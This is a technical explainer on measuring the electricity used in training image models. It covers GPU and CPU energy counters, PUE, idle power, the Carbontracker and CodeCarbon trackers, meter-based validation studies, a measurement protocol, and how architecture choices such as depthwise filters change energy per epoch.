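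Access to the counters is often the bigger problem. In 2020 Linux restricted them to administrators because researchers had shown that an attacker could use power readings to extract secrets such as encryption keys. An administrator can give a group of users access in a few minutes with the commands in CodeCarbon's *Improve Measurement Accuracy with RAPL*. Most containers and virtual machines don't have the counters, according to CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so someone who rents a GPU in the cloud usually has to estimate the CPU's energy use.

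### Cooling and PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses requires another 0.2 kilowatt-hours for cooling, power distribution and other overhead.

PUE varies widely between data centres. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives an average of 1.09 for its large data centres in 2024. Davis, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which surveys data centres, reports an average of 1.58 per site, or 1.47 when larger sites count for more. For the same server energy, a PUE of 1.58 gives a total 45% higher than a PUE of 1.09. The site's own annual average is therefore much better for estimating energy use than a general one.

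PUE applies to the power of the whole computer, including its fans and power supply, but trackers multiply it by the power of only the GPU, CPU and memory. Suppose those three draw 600 watts, the server draws 800 at the wall, and the site's PUE is 1.2. The correct total is 800 × 1.2 = 960 watts, but a tracker with the right PUE gives 720. A tracker that used the survey average of 1.58 would give 948, which is close only because the PUE that is too high offsets the missing server power.

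When two models train on the same equipment at the same site, PUE multiplies both results equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. It matters when calculating a total or comparing sites.

### Idle power on a shared server

A server uses a lot of electricity just by being on. When several people share one, there are three reasonable ways to divide this idle power:

- Charge all of it to the job. This suits a job that has the whole server to itself.
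- Charge a share, such as a quarter for one GPU out of four. This suits a server with several users, because charging each of them for all of it would count the same electricity several times.
- Charge none of it, by subtracting the idle power from the reading. This suits the question of how much extra electricity a job caused on a server that would have been on anyway.

Anthony and colleagues argue against the third method. They say the machines wouldn't exist if nobody used them, so users should take responsibility for the idle power during the time they reserve. They add that software cannot easily separate idle power from the rest.

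The method of counting idle power can affect an energy estimate more than the choice of model. On Kocher and colleagues' four-GPU server, the GPU and CPU sensors did not measure 783 watts of idle power. On another machine, Wilson and colleagues' ResNet-50 took 40.7 minutes and 0.394 kWh per epoch. Over an epoch of that length, the 783 watts would add 0.53 kWh under the first method, which counts all of it, 0.13 kWh under the second, which counts a quarter, and nothing under the third.

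### How Carbontracker computes its total

Carbontracker is a free Python program. The user adds one line at the start of each epoch and another at the end, and a separate thread samples the power of each device in between. Anthony and colleagues give the formula as:

energy = PUE × the sum, over all epochs and devices, of average power × epoch duration

The devices are NVIDIA GPUs, read through NVML, and Intel CPUs and memory, read through RAPL. In tests on three datasets, monitoring changed the average epoch time by −0.6% to +1.1%, which is within the normal variation between epochs.

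The program takes a sample every 10 seconds by default, according to its instructions as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *carbontracker*. A 40-minute epoch therefore gives about 240 samples, which is plenty if they fall at different points in the training step, but a two-minute epoch gives only 12. On an A100, whose sensor averages over 25 milliseconds, those 12 samples would cover 0.3 seconds of work. A shorter interval would be better for epochs this short.

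On clusters that use the Slurm scheduler, Carbontracker counts only the GPUs assigned to the job. If it can't identify them, it counts every GPU in the machine. Since version 1.1.7, it has left out the CPU when it lacks permission to read RAPL, and it prints a message about the omission. Someone who misses the message may mistake the GPU figure for the total. Users can instead enter the CPU's rated power, and the program counts half of it by default.

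The same measurement can also give different totals in different versions of Carbontracker. The first versions used a PUE of 1.58, later ones used 1.67 and then 1.55, and versions since 2.0.0 have used a newer Uptime Institute average, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of carbontracker*. The change from 1.67 to 1.55 lowers a result by 7%. Version 2.1.0 also corrected a fault in the memory readings. Carbontracker can also predict the energy of a full run from its first epochs.

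### How CodeCarbon computes its total

CodeCarbon, another free Python program, covers the same three components. The formula in CodeCarbon's *Methodology* is:

emissions = the sum, over all intervals, of (power × interval length × PUE) × carbon intensity

CodeCarbon calculates the energy used before applying the carbon intensity. On a recent GPU, it reads the energy counter every 15 seconds by default and subtracts the previous reading. The long interval does little harm because the difference includes the energy used between readings. For a GPU without a counter, CodeCarbon samples the power once a second and takes the average. If NVML isn't available, the total leaves out the GPU.

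For the CPU, CodeCarbon uses RAPL if it can. Otherwise it estimates the power from the processor's rated power and how busy it is. By default the estimate is:

power = rated power × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)

At half load, CodeCarbon's default curve gives 21% of the rated power. An optional "process" mode counts only the user's own program and replaces the curve with a straight line. A program that keeps half the cores busy is then assigned 50% of the rated power, more than twice as much for the same work. Neither the curve nor the line has a source, according to the documentation. On the processors that CodeCarbon's developers tested, the default estimate ranged from about 60% below the RAPL reading to about 190% above it. CodeCarbon logs a warning when it switches to the estimate, but the warning is easy to miss in a notebook.

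CodeCarbon also includes the memory's power. It estimates the number of modules from the total capacity and counts 5 watts for each of the first four, then slightly less for each additional one. A server with 128 GB and one with 1,000 GB both get 38 watts. Version 2 instead counted 3 watts for every 8 GB, which gives 48 watts for the first server and 375 for the second.

When jobs share a GPU, CodeCarbon attributes all of the GPU's energy use to each job, even in process mode. If two jobs share a GPU that draws 300 watts for an hour, each job's tracker records 0.3 kWh, for a total of 0.6 kWh, twice what the GPU used.

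CodeCarbon's default PUE is 1.0, so unless the user sets another value, the total includes nothing for cooling. A Carbontracker version that uses a PUE of 1.55 reports 55% more energy from the same sensor readings. If the user sets a PUE, CodeCarbon applies it to the CPU, GPU and memory figures as well as to the total, so multiplying any of them by the PUE again would count the cooling twice.

### Rated-power estimates

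The simplest method requires no sensors. It multiplies the length of the run by the GPU's rated power, which is the sustained power its maker designed it to draw. The ML Emissions Calculator, a web page where users enter their hardware and training time, works this way.

An estimate based on rated power usually overstates the GPU's power, because few jobs keep a GPU at its limit, but it leaves out the power used by the rest of the machine. In Kocher and colleagues' tests, an H100 rated at 700 watts drew between 146 and 305 watts while training small networks, so the rated power was 2.3 to 4.8 times the GPU's actual draw.

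### A four-GPU server on a laboratory meter

Kocher and colleagues (2025) checked whether the measurements behind a benchmark for designing energy-efficient networks were sound. The benchmark's code recorded GPU power with nvidia-smi. The researchers connected a calibrated laboratory meter to the power supplies of a server with four H100s, two Intel processors and 2,000 GB of memory. They then trained 500 convolutional networks, chosen at random from the benchmark, each on a single GPU. They used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 images, each 64 pixels square.

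The meter measured the whole server, so they estimated the GPU's power by subtracting the RAPL readings for the CPU and memory, then a fixed amount for the parts that no sensor covers. This amount was 783 watts when the server was idle and 941 watts when a stress test loaded the CPU and memory. They used 811 watts, the amount while the CPU was calculating large prime numbers.

They followed this with smaller tests of 20 networks each, using all four GPUs, NVML and CodeCarbon.

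| Reading | Networks | Correlation with the meter, per epoch | Correlation with the meter, whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nvidia-smi, one GPU | 500 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| nvidia-smi, four GPUs | 20 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| NVML, one GPU | 20 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CodeCarbon, one GPU | 20 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The poor result for nvidia-smi came from missing samples. The script was meant to take ten samples a second, or about 118 in an average epoch of 11.8 seconds, but in 39% of epochs it recorded ten or fewer in the whole epoch. All of those epochs appeared to use little power. Without them, the correlation rose to 0.95. NVML reads the same sensor and did not have this problem, so the fault lay in the use of nvidia-smi, though Kocher and colleagues did not find out exactly why. An ImageNet epoch is much longer than 11.8 seconds and might be less affected, but NVML is just as easy to use from a script and is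 the safer choice.

Over whole runs on one GPU, nvidia-smi's readings had a correlation of 0.99 with the meter's but were consistently lower. The median shortfall was 8.3 watt-hours, about 12% of the 67 watt-hours used in the median run.

CodeCarbon's totals, before any PUE, were up to 10.3% below the meter's reading for the whole server. They were this close because two large errors nearly cancelled out. The version Kocher and colleagues tested used the old memory rule, which gave 750 watts for 2,000 GB. They put the memory's real power at 12 watts but don't explain how they measured it. Even if the true figure were 100 watts, the estimate would be 650 watts too high. CodeCarbon also left out the roughly 800 watts that no sensor covers.

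They then replaced the memory estimate with their own measurements of the missing power. Using the idle and stress-test figures as limits gave totals from 8.9% too low to 3.6% too high. With the prime-number figure as the lower limit, the largest error was 6.6%.

The 158-watt difference between 783 and 941 watts changed the error by 12.5 percentage points, so the server was drawing about 1,260 watts in total, and the sensors covered only about a third of that. CodeCarbon's current rule would estimate about 70 watts for this server's memory, if it assumes 128 GB modules as it does for a 1,000 GB server. That estimate is much more accurate, but it removes most of the memory overestimate that had accidentally compensated for power the sensors missed. The current version would probably report less than half of this server's real total.

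### A workstation on a plug-in meter

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, checked CodeCarbon and rated-power estimates against a plug-in energy meter of a type that costs less than €10. The tests ran on a workstation with an Intel i9-13900K processor and an RTX 4090 GPU. A camera photographed the meter's display at the start and end of each test, and software read the digits.

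Fischer tested 30 image classifiers on ImageNet pictures for two minutes each and 20 language models on written prompts for 15 minutes each, and ran every test three times. All the models were already trained, so the study covers inference, not training.

CodeCarbon ranked the models roughly correctly, but its readings were always too low, usually by 20 to 30% and often by more than 100 watts. Correcting a reading means multiplying it by 1.25 if it is 20% low, or by 1.43 if it is 30% low.

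The rated-power estimates were up to 40% too high for small models and up to 40% too low for large ones. They were most accurate for medium-sized models, where overstating the GPU's power happened to offset leaving out the rest of the machine. Fischer took a rated power of 300 watts for the RTX 4090 from the ML Emissions Calculator, but NVIDIA rates it at 450 watts. The correct rating would have raised every estimate, increasing the error for small models and reducing it for large ones. The 40% figure is therefore partly the result of a wrong table entry, which is a common risk with this method.

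Both methods were far less accurate when the models ran on the CPU alone. For nearly all the classifiers, the error in joules per 1,000 images was more than ten times as large as on the GPU. Much of the increase is because a CPU takes longer to process the same images, so any error in watts is multiplied by a longer running time.

CodeCarbon should also underestimate the energy used in training, because it doesn't count the electricity used by the motherboard, fans and power supply. The size of the error may differ, though. Training on ImageNet keeps the drives and CPU busy reading and decoding images, and it usually keeps the GPU near full power for hours, so the fans work harder and the power supply wastes more. CodeCarbon will probably miss more watts as a result, but the GPU also uses more power, so the percentage error could rise or fall. Estimates based on rated power should be too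 low for training that keeps the GPU fully occupied, as they were for Fischer's large models. Input-bound runs should resemble Fischer's small models.

### Why the two studies found different errors

CodeCarbon looks more accurate in Kocher and colleagues' study, with an error of at most 10.3%, compared with 20 to 30% in Fischer's. The main reason is that Fischer used version 3.0.1, after CodeCarbon had dropped its rule of 3 watts per 8 GB of memory. On a workstation with 64 GB, though, even the old rule would have added only 24 watts, far less than the gap of 100 watts.

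The machines also differ. A large server has many fans and several power supplies, and three of the four GPUs were idle in Kocher and colleagues' tests. CodeCarbon missed about 800 watts on the server, compared with roughly 100 on the workstation. Neither percentage can be applied to another computer. However, Kocher and colleagues found that the gap between CodeCarbon and the meter stayed fairly constant in watts during training, so a user can measure the gap once on a given machine and add it to later results.

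### Choosing a method

The GPU's energy counter, read through NVML, is enough to compare models or settings on one machine, unless the change affects how much work the CPU does. In that case, RAPL readings are needed too.

A meter at the wall can measure the total electricity used by a run. Most modern servers also have a built-in management controller that records the power of the whole machine, and an administrator can supply its readings. The controller may record only one value every five minutes, but that is enough for an epoch of an hour or a run of several days at steady load.

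If a meter is available only briefly, it can be run alongside a tracker for a few minutes of real training. The difference between their readings in watts, multiplied by the length of the full run, is the energy to add to the tracker's total. On a rented machine that can't be metered, a tracker alone will probably give a total that is too low, and its log should show whether it measured or estimated the CPU's power. A rated-power estimate is a last resort for runs that nobody measured, and a reasonable error margin for it is at least 40% either way. The final total from any of these methods needs to be multiplied once by the site's PUE, unless the tracker has already done so.

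## Measuring one epoch step by step

Carefully measuring one ImageNet epoch on a single GPU takes about a working day, most of it spent repeating the epoch. The main precaution is keeping everything else on the machine unchanged throughout.

### Before training starts

The measurement should run on a fully reserved machine, even if the training uses only one of its GPUs. A GPU's sensor covers every program running on that GPU, and the CPU's counters cover every program on the machine. Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023) also explain in *How to Estimate Carbon Footprint When Training Deep Learning Models?* that users who reserve only part of a machine on the French research cluster Grid5000 don't get the privileges needed to read the CPU's counters. On a shared machine, the GPU's energy reading is still usable if nobody else is using that GPU, but the CPU's is not.

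Next, fix the settings that affect the amount of work or its speed, and write them down. These include:

- the versions of the GPU driver, the training software and the tracker
- the batch size
- the image size (a 256-by-256 image has 31% more pixels than a 224-by-224 one)
- the precision, meaning the number format the GPU calculates in, usually 32 or 16 bits
- the number of CPU processes that load and prepare images

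The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, has much less effect on the energy used in one epoch. Geißler, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Training*, trained small classifiers with 16 combinations of batch size and learning rate on three types of GPU. Batch size had the largest effect on energy per epoch, and learning rate had no recognisable effect. The learning rate did change how many epochs the models needed, so it affects the energy used in a whole run.

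The next step is to record the idle power for about five minutes with the same sensors used for training. An idle H100 in Kocher and colleagues' server drew 75 watts, which would come to 0.05 kWh over a 40-minute epoch. Reporting the idle power lets readers subtract it or divide it between users. Measuring it again after the last run shows whether someone else's job has started in the meantime.

### During training

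The average should exclude the first epoch of each run, because the GPU starts cold, the software may spend the first steps testing which routines run fastest, and the images may not be in main memory yet. Anthony and colleagues found that the first epoch often took less time and energy than later ones.

In the sample output in the Carbontracker paper, the tool monitored one epoch and predicted that 100 epochs would use 1.16 kWh, but they used 1.33 kWh. The predicted time was within 1% of the real one, so the first epoch took about as long as the others but drew about 12% less power. Those epochs lasted only 70 seconds, and a cold start should matter less in a 40-minute ImageNet epoch. On ImageNet, the first epoch may use more energy than the rest if the GPU has to wait for the drive to supply the files.

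Carbontracker's default setting makes this mistake easy. The program monitors only the first epoch unless the user sets `monitor_epochs` to another number, or to −1 for all epochs, according to the instructions Anthony and colleagues publish with it.

The training script should read the energy counters just before an epoch's first training step and just after its last. Because the script hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting, it should let the GPU finish before each reading. Otherwise the energy used by the last few training steps will be counted as validation energy.

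If the GPU has no energy counter, the script has to sample the power, and it should save the number of samples in each epoch. In the faulty nvidia-smi data that Kocher and colleagues examined, the number of samples had a correlation of 0.57 with the reported energy, when ideally the two would be unrelated. *ePACT* (2026) describes a system that keeps language-model servers to an energy target. The system calculates energy from timestamped power readings and keeps the energy counter's values as a check.

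Measurements should separate training from validation, because a validation image takes less energy to process than a training image. The training figure should also exclude the energy used to save the model to disk.

The last step is to log the throughput, the CPU's energy, the GPU's utilisation and the time the script spends waiting for each new batch. The waiting time is the most direct sign of an input-bound run. Utilisation, as nvidia-smi reports it, is the share of time in which the GPU was running at least one task, however small. A low figure usually means the GPU is waiting, but the GPU can show high utilisation without drawing full power. When Kocher and colleagues trained networks on four H100s at once, utilisation and power had a correlation of −0.03.

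The following listing puts the steps together:

```
save the settings and software versions
record idle power for 5 minutes

for run in 1 to 3:
    create a new, untrained model
    for epoch in 1 to 4:
        a = read_meters()
        waiting = train(all training images)
        b = read_meters()
        validate(all validation images)
        c = read_meters()
        if epoch > 1:
            save (b - a) as training
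            save (c - b) as validation
            save waiting, GPU utilisation

read_meters():
    wait until the GPU has finished its work
    return time, GPU energy, CPU energy
```

The CPU's energy counter can restart during an epoch, so a background process has to keep a running total. Carbontracker users can also measure training separately from validation by calling `epoch_start` before the training steps and `epoch_end` before validation.

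### Repeating the measurement and reporting it

The listing trains the model from scratch three times. Twelve epochs in a single run would take as long but give less information, because they would share starting conditions and perhaps a disturbance. When comparing two models, alternating their runs helps keep a hot afternoon or a busy storage system from affecting only one.

For a ResNet-50 at the speed Wilson and colleagues measured, twelve epochs take a little over eight hours and use about 4.7 kWh. If that is too long, a few minutes of steady training after the warm-up can replace a full epoch if the measurement is scaled up to the full number of steps. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues conclude from their tests that measuring part of a training run and extrapolating seems to work.

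The result should include the mean, the standard deviation and the number of runs. Suppose three runs average 0.392, 0.394 and 0.399 kWh per epoch. The mean is 0.395 kWh and the standard deviation is 0.004 kWh, or about 1%. That 1% covers only the variation between runs. If the card's power sensor reads 5% low, it reads low in all three runs, so the sensor's error should be reported separately.

Many published measurements have fewer repeats than this. Geißler and colleagues ran each experiment twice, which is hardly enough to estimate the spread between runs. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues ran most of theirs two or three times to check that the numbers were consistent, but they report values from single runs.

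Skipping a step often leaves a recognisable trace in the results:

| Skipped step | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Reserving the machine | CPU energy or epoch time changes between runs for no visible reason |
| Fixing the settings | Two runs of the same model differ by a steady amount in every epoch |
| Recording idle power | Nobody can work out how much electricity the machine would have used anyway |
| Leaving out the warm-up | The first epoch of every run is off in the same direction |
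| Reading energy at epoch boundaries | The stages don't add up to the total for the run |
| Separating validation | Energy per training image is up to 4% too high |
| Logging speed and waiting time | A slow epoch has no explanation |
| Repeating the run | A difference of a few percent between two models may be chance |
| Reporting the spread | Readers can't judge whether a small difference is real |

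### Three models on one A100

Wilson and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a ResNet-50 and a Swin-T on the full ImageNet-1K, running each model three times for ten epochs. They used one A100 GPU in a DGX A100, an NVIDIA server with eight of these GPUs, and recorded the energy with Carbontracker. The table shows the time and energy they measured. Its last three columns are calculated from those measurements, assuming 1,281,167 images per epoch.

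| Model | Time per epoch | Energy per epoch | Average power (calculated) | Throughput (calculated) | Energy per image (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 35.2 min | 0.2798 kWh | 477 W | 607 images/s | 0.79 J |
| ResNet-50 | 40.7 min | 0.3940 kWh | 581 W | 525 images/s | 1.11 J |
| Swin-T | 58.7 min | 0.7002 kWh | 716 W | 364 images/s | 1.97 J |

For Swin-T, one epoch used 0.7002 kWh (2.52 million joules) and took 58.7 minutes (3,522 seconds). Dividing the energy by the time gives 716 watts, and dividing the number of images by the time gives 364 images per second. The energy per image is therefore 716 ÷ 364 = 1.97 joules. If the measured times include validation, the true training throughputs are up to 4% higher.

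The paper also reports totals of 71 kWh and 114 hours for the whole experiment, which included the same models on a smaller dataset. Multiplying every per-epoch figure by 30 and adding the results gives 71.0 kWh and 113.7 hours, so the averages cover all 30 epochs, including the first epoch of each run. Including the first epochs probably has little effect on the averages. If they used 13% less energy than the rest, as in Anthony and colleagues' sample output, having three of them among the 30 would lower the average by only 1.3%.

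The details that Wilson and colleagues leave out matter more: the batch size, the precision, the image-loading settings, the version of Carbontracker and the spread between runs. Someone who got a different result on another A100 wouldn't know which of these to check first.

### Why the power is too high for one GPU

NVIDIA rates the A100 in this server at 400 watts, and all three calculated powers are above that, so the energy figures must include something besides the GPU. The likely additions are other devices in the server and a PUE factor for the data centre's cooling and other overhead.

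Wilson and colleagues say they counted both the CPU and the GPU, but they don't mention a PUE. Carbontracker normally applies one, which was 1.55 in some versions.

Working backwards from the calculated powers shows which combinations are possible. Each row of the next table gives the power left for the GPU under a different assumption about what Carbontracker counted. The 350 and 100 watt figures are illustrative.

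| Assumption | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU only, no PUE | 477 W | 581 W | 716 W | No |
| GPU only, PUE of 1.55 | 308 W | 375 W | 462 W | No, Swin-T is over 400 W |
| GPU and 350 W of other devices, no PUE | 127 W | 231 W | 366 W | Yes |
| GPU and 100 W of other devices, PUE of 1.55 | 208 W | 275 W | 362 W | Yes |

A PUE of 1.55 brings the two ResNets under the limit, but not Swin-T. Other devices must therefore have used some of the energy, as Wilson and colleagues' description implies. During the Swin-T runs, those devices drew at least 316 watts if no PUE was applied, or at least 62 watts if the PUE was 1.55.

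The CPU is the obvious candidate, but it is unclear how Carbontracker measured it. The DGX A100 has two AMD CPUs, and Geißler and colleagues reported only GPU energy because Carbontracker could track only Intel CPUs. Newer versions of Linux make AMD's energy counters available through the same files as Intel's, so Carbontracker may have read them anyway. If so, it counted all the energy both CPUs used, including any used for other people's jobs on the other seven GPUs.

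Carbontracker may also have estimated the CPU's power. According to its documentation, when it can't measure a processor's power in a container or virtual machine, it assumes half the rated power, which would be 225 watts in total for two processors rated at 225 watts each. Without a PUE, this would leave the GPU drawing 491 watts for Swin-T, which is too high. With a PUE of 1.55, it would leave 83 watts for ResNet-34, barely more than Kocher and colleagues' H100 drew when idle. An estimate for both processors therefore doesn't fit well, though an estimate for one could.

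Another possibility is that Carbontracker counted the other GPUs, as it does when it can't identify the ones assigned to the job. Seven idle A100s drawing 50 watts each would account for the 350 watts in the table's third row.

The choice between these explanations affects comparisons between models as well as the totals, because a PUE cancels out of a ratio and a fixed number of watts from other devices does not. In the published figures, Swin-T uses 2.5 times as much energy per image as ResNet-34. For the GPU alone, the ratio would be 4.8 under the assumptions in the third row and 2.9 under those in the fourth.

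A reader could settle most of this from Carbontracker's log, which lists the devices the program found at startup. In Anthony and colleagues' sample output, these are one GPU and two CPUs. The version number identifies the default PUE. Geißler and colleagues avoided the problem by turning off the PUE factor and reporting that they had.

### Whether the GPU was waiting for images

The two ResNets were probably input-bound at least part of the time. Wilson and colleagues' A100 processed 525 images per second. In 2021, when the A100 was NVIDIA's fastest data-centre GPU, Ridnik and colleagues' ResNet-50 processed about 625 images per second on each GPU. The comparison is rough because Ridnik and colleagues had shrunk their images in advance, and the two groups may have used different numerical precision.

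Wilson and colleagues' own results are better evidence. On a dataset 25% smaller, their ResNet-50 ran at about 659 images per second. At that speed, an epoch on the full dataset would take 32 minutes, but it took 40.7. If the settings were the same, something other than the GPU's speed added at least eight minutes. ResNet-34 needs slightly less arithmetic per image than ResNet-50, yet it reached only 607 images per second on the full dataset. Swin-T ran at nearly the same speed on both datasets, which suggests that the GPU limited its speed.

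The power figures support this too. The Swin-T runs drew 239 watts more than the ResNet-34 runs. The extra power almost certainly came from the GPU, because the CPU had fewer images to prepare each second for Swin-T. The GPU could draw no more than about 400 watts for Swin-T, so it drew at most about 161 watts for ResNet-34 if the figures include no PUE, or about 246 watts if they include a PUE of 1.55. Either way, the GPU ran well below its maximum power for ResNet-34. Waiting for images would explain this, although a GPU can also draw less power when a model's operations don't keep all of its circuits busy. The estimate assumes that other people's jobs didn't add much more to the CPU's power during the Swin-T runs than during the ResNet-34 runs.

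Slow loading would also have raised the ResNets' energy per image, so the 1.11 joules for ResNet-50 may depend a good deal on this server and its storage.

Anyone with access to the machine can test for this in a few minutes by keeping a single batch of images in the GPU's memory and training on it repeatedly, so the GPU never waits for a new one. If a ResNet-50 that normally runs at 525 images per second then reaches 1,000, the GPU needs only 21 of the epoch's 40.7 minutes and spends the rest waiting.

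## How the choice of architecture changes energy per epoch

When models differ greatly in size, their counts of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, are a rough guide to how much electricity they need. The count depends only on the model and the image size, so anyone can work it out without a GPU. But two models with equal counts can differ threefold in energy, partly because a GPU spends much of its time moving data instead of calculating.

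Researchers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as either one floating-point operation (FLOP) or two. Liu and colleagues count them as one and report 4.5 billion FLOPs per image for ConvNeXt-T, their smallest ConvNeXt. *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures* (Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo, 2026) reports 8.9 billion for the same model because it counts them as two.

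### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

A GPU has to fetch numbers from its memory before it can calculate with them, and then write the results back. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte moved. The roofline model uses this number to set an upper limit on speed:

operations per second ≤ the smaller of (peak calculation rate) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

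Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can supply or accept per second. On a graph of speed against intensity, the maximum speed rises and then levels off. The intensity at which it levels off, called the ridge point, equals the peak calculation rate divided by the bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits speed below the ridge point, and the peak calculation rate limits it above.

NVIDIA lists the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second and its memory bandwidth as 1.555 trillion bytes per second. The ratio of the two, called the ridge point, is about 200 operations per byte.

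This comparison uses a batch of 64 images and one layer from each of two models. The first layer is a 7-by-7 depthwise filter near the start of ConvNeXt-T, where each image is represented by a 56-by-56 grid with 96 channels, so the batch has 19.3 million values. Each result takes 49 multiplications and 49 additions, which makes 1.89 billion operations for the batch. If the GPU reads each value once and writes each result once, at 2 bytes each, it moves 77 million bytes.

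The second layer is a matrix product in ViT-Base that turns the 768 numbers describing each patch into 3,072 new ones. The batch has 12,544 patches.

| | Depthwise filter, ConvNeXt-T | Matrix product, ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.89 billion | 59.2 billion |
| Bytes moved | 77 million | 101 million |
| Arithmetic intensity | 24.5 | 586 |
| Time to calculate at the peak rate | 6 µs | 190 µs |
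| Time to move the data | 50 µs | 65 µs |
| Shortest possible time | 50 µs | 190 µs |

The matrix product requires 31 times as many operations as the depthwise filter but takes less than four times as long. During the depthwise filter, the GPU can reach at most 12% of its peak rate of 312 TFLOPS. In practice it reaches less, because depthwise filters are poorly suited to the tensor cores, the matrix-multiplying circuits that make the peak rate possible.

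The reason is how often the GPU reuses each number it fetches. A depthwise filter works on one channel at a time, so each value contributes to only 49 results, compared with 3,072 in the matrix product. An ordinary convolution also reuses its data heavily, because every input channel feeds every output channel.

Some operations add few FLOPs but still take time because they have to move a whole layer's data. NVIDIA's *Tensor Core Performance* lists an intensity of 0.17 for the addition at the end of a ResNet shortcut and 0.25 for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Intensity also depends on the batch size. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* lists an intensity of 315 for a fully connected layer with 512 inputs in a batch and 1 for the same layer with a single input.

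### Depthwise filters on real GPUs

Designers like depthwise convolutions because they sharply reduce the FLOP count. In *Beyond MACs*, Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni (2026) tested how much this reduction increases speed. They built small artificial networks, some with only depthwise convolutions and others with only ordinary ones, and measured how fast the untrained networks processed images. One ordinary network needed 463 million multiply-adds per image and processed 12,722 images per second on a GPU. A depthwise network with a similar layout needed 42 million, about an eleventh as many, but processed only 10,526 images per second.

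They also tested the building block used in MobileNet and EfficientNet, two families of small convolutional networks. Replacing the block's depthwise filter and the layer before it with one ordinary convolution always increased the number of operations. But the new block was faster at many sizes, and was slower mainly where the layer had at least 256 channels and a grid of at least 56 by 56.

The shape of the data affects GPU speed even without depthwise filters. Nottebaum and colleagues compared ordinary convolutions on a 224-by-224 grid with 24 channels and on a 28-by-28 grid with 196 channels. The operation counts were about equal, but the GPU processed 3.3 times as many images per second with the smaller grid.

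In *InceptionNeXt*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured the training speed of full-size models. On an A100, ConvNeXt-T trained at 575 images per second and ResNet-50 at 969, although their FLOP counts are similar. If the GPU drew the same power for both, ConvNeXt-T would use 69% more energy per image. Smaller filters made ConvNeXt faster but less accurate. Their own design, InceptionNeXt, leaves some channels unfiltered and uses small or narrow filters on the rest, which closes most of the speed gap with ResNet-50.

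Yu and colleagues also trained DeiT-B, which has the same architecture as ViT-Base and needs almost four times as many operations per image as ConvNeXt-T. It nearly matched ConvNeXt-T's speed on the A100, but ran at half ConvNeXt-T's speed on an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming GPU that did the arithmetic in ordinary 32-bit numbers without tensor cores. The roofline model predicts this kind of change, because slower arithmetic slows a network more if it does more operations per image.

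### Seven models on two P100s

None of these studies measured training energy, but Cortes and colleagues measured it for seven models trained with the same settings on two NVIDIA P100s. The P100 is a data-centre GPU two generations older than the A100. They used 10,000 ImageNet images, ten from each class, and trained each model once, for 40 epochs with 64 images per GPU in each batch. The energy figures come from NVML and cover only the GPUs.

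The models include two MobileNets, two EfficientNets and ConvNeXt-T, all of which use depthwise filters. The other two are versions of ViT-Base. ViT-B/16 uses the usual 16-by-16-pixel patches, and ViT-B/32 uses 32-by-32-pixel patches, so it processes a quarter as many.

The last column of the table divides each model's energy by its GFLOPs and compares the result with ViT-B/16's.

| Model | GFLOPs per image | Energy | Time | Average power (calculated) | Energy per GFLOP, ViT-B/16 = 1 (calculated) |
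|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 0.113 | 0.137 kWh | 3,847 s | 128 W | 13.5 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.433 | 0.287 kWh | 5,584 s | 185 W | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.772 | 0.457 kWh | 7,858 s | 209 W | 6.6 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 1.139 | 0.611 kWh | 10,640 s | 207 W | 6.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 8.727 | 0.833 kWh | 9,935 s | 302 W | 1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 8.911 | 2.579 kWh | 38,304 s | 242 W | 3.2 |
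| ViT-B/16 | 33.701 | 3.026 kWh | 32,680 s | 333 W | 1.0 |

The powers must cover both GPUs together, because 333 watts is more than the 300-watt rating of a single P100 of this type.

Across the seven models, FLOPs and energy had a correlation of 0.85, but this depends a good deal on ViT-B/16, which has almost four times as many FLOPs as any other model. Without it, the correlation is 0.79 and, with only six models, no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Training time predicts energy much better, with a correlation of 0.97 across all seven.

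Energy per epoch varies mostly because the time per epoch varies. ViT-B/16 used 22 times as much energy as MobileNetV3-Small because it ran 8.5 times as long at 2.6 times the power. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/32 have almost the same FLOP count, but ConvNeXt-T used 3.1 times the energy because it took 3.9 times as long, although it drew 20% less power. ConvNeXt-T did about a quarter of the arithmetic of ViT-B/16, but took 17% longer and used only 15% less energy.

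### Problems with the P100 results

MobileNetV3-Small processed 400,000 training images in 3,847 seconds, or 104 images per second, on two P100 GPUs. Wilson and colleagues trained ResNet-50 at 525 images per second on a single A100, even though ResNet-50 needs about 70 times as much arithmetic per image. A P100 is slower than an A100, but not by nearly enough to explain why MobileNetV3-Small trained more slowly.

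Slow image preparation is one possible cause. The two GPUs together drew 128 watts, so they were probably idle for much of the run. Validation is another possible cause. Cortes and colleagues report accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images but don't say how often they tested the models. If they tested after every epoch, the GPUs processed five validation images for every training image, or 624 images per second in total.

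Training on an image takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as predicting its class, because computing the gradients takes about twice as much as the prediction. With a full validation pass after every epoch, each epoch would include the equivalent of 30,000 predictions for training and 50,000 for validation, so validation would account for about 63% of the arithmetic. A single pass at the end of the run would reduce that share to 4%.

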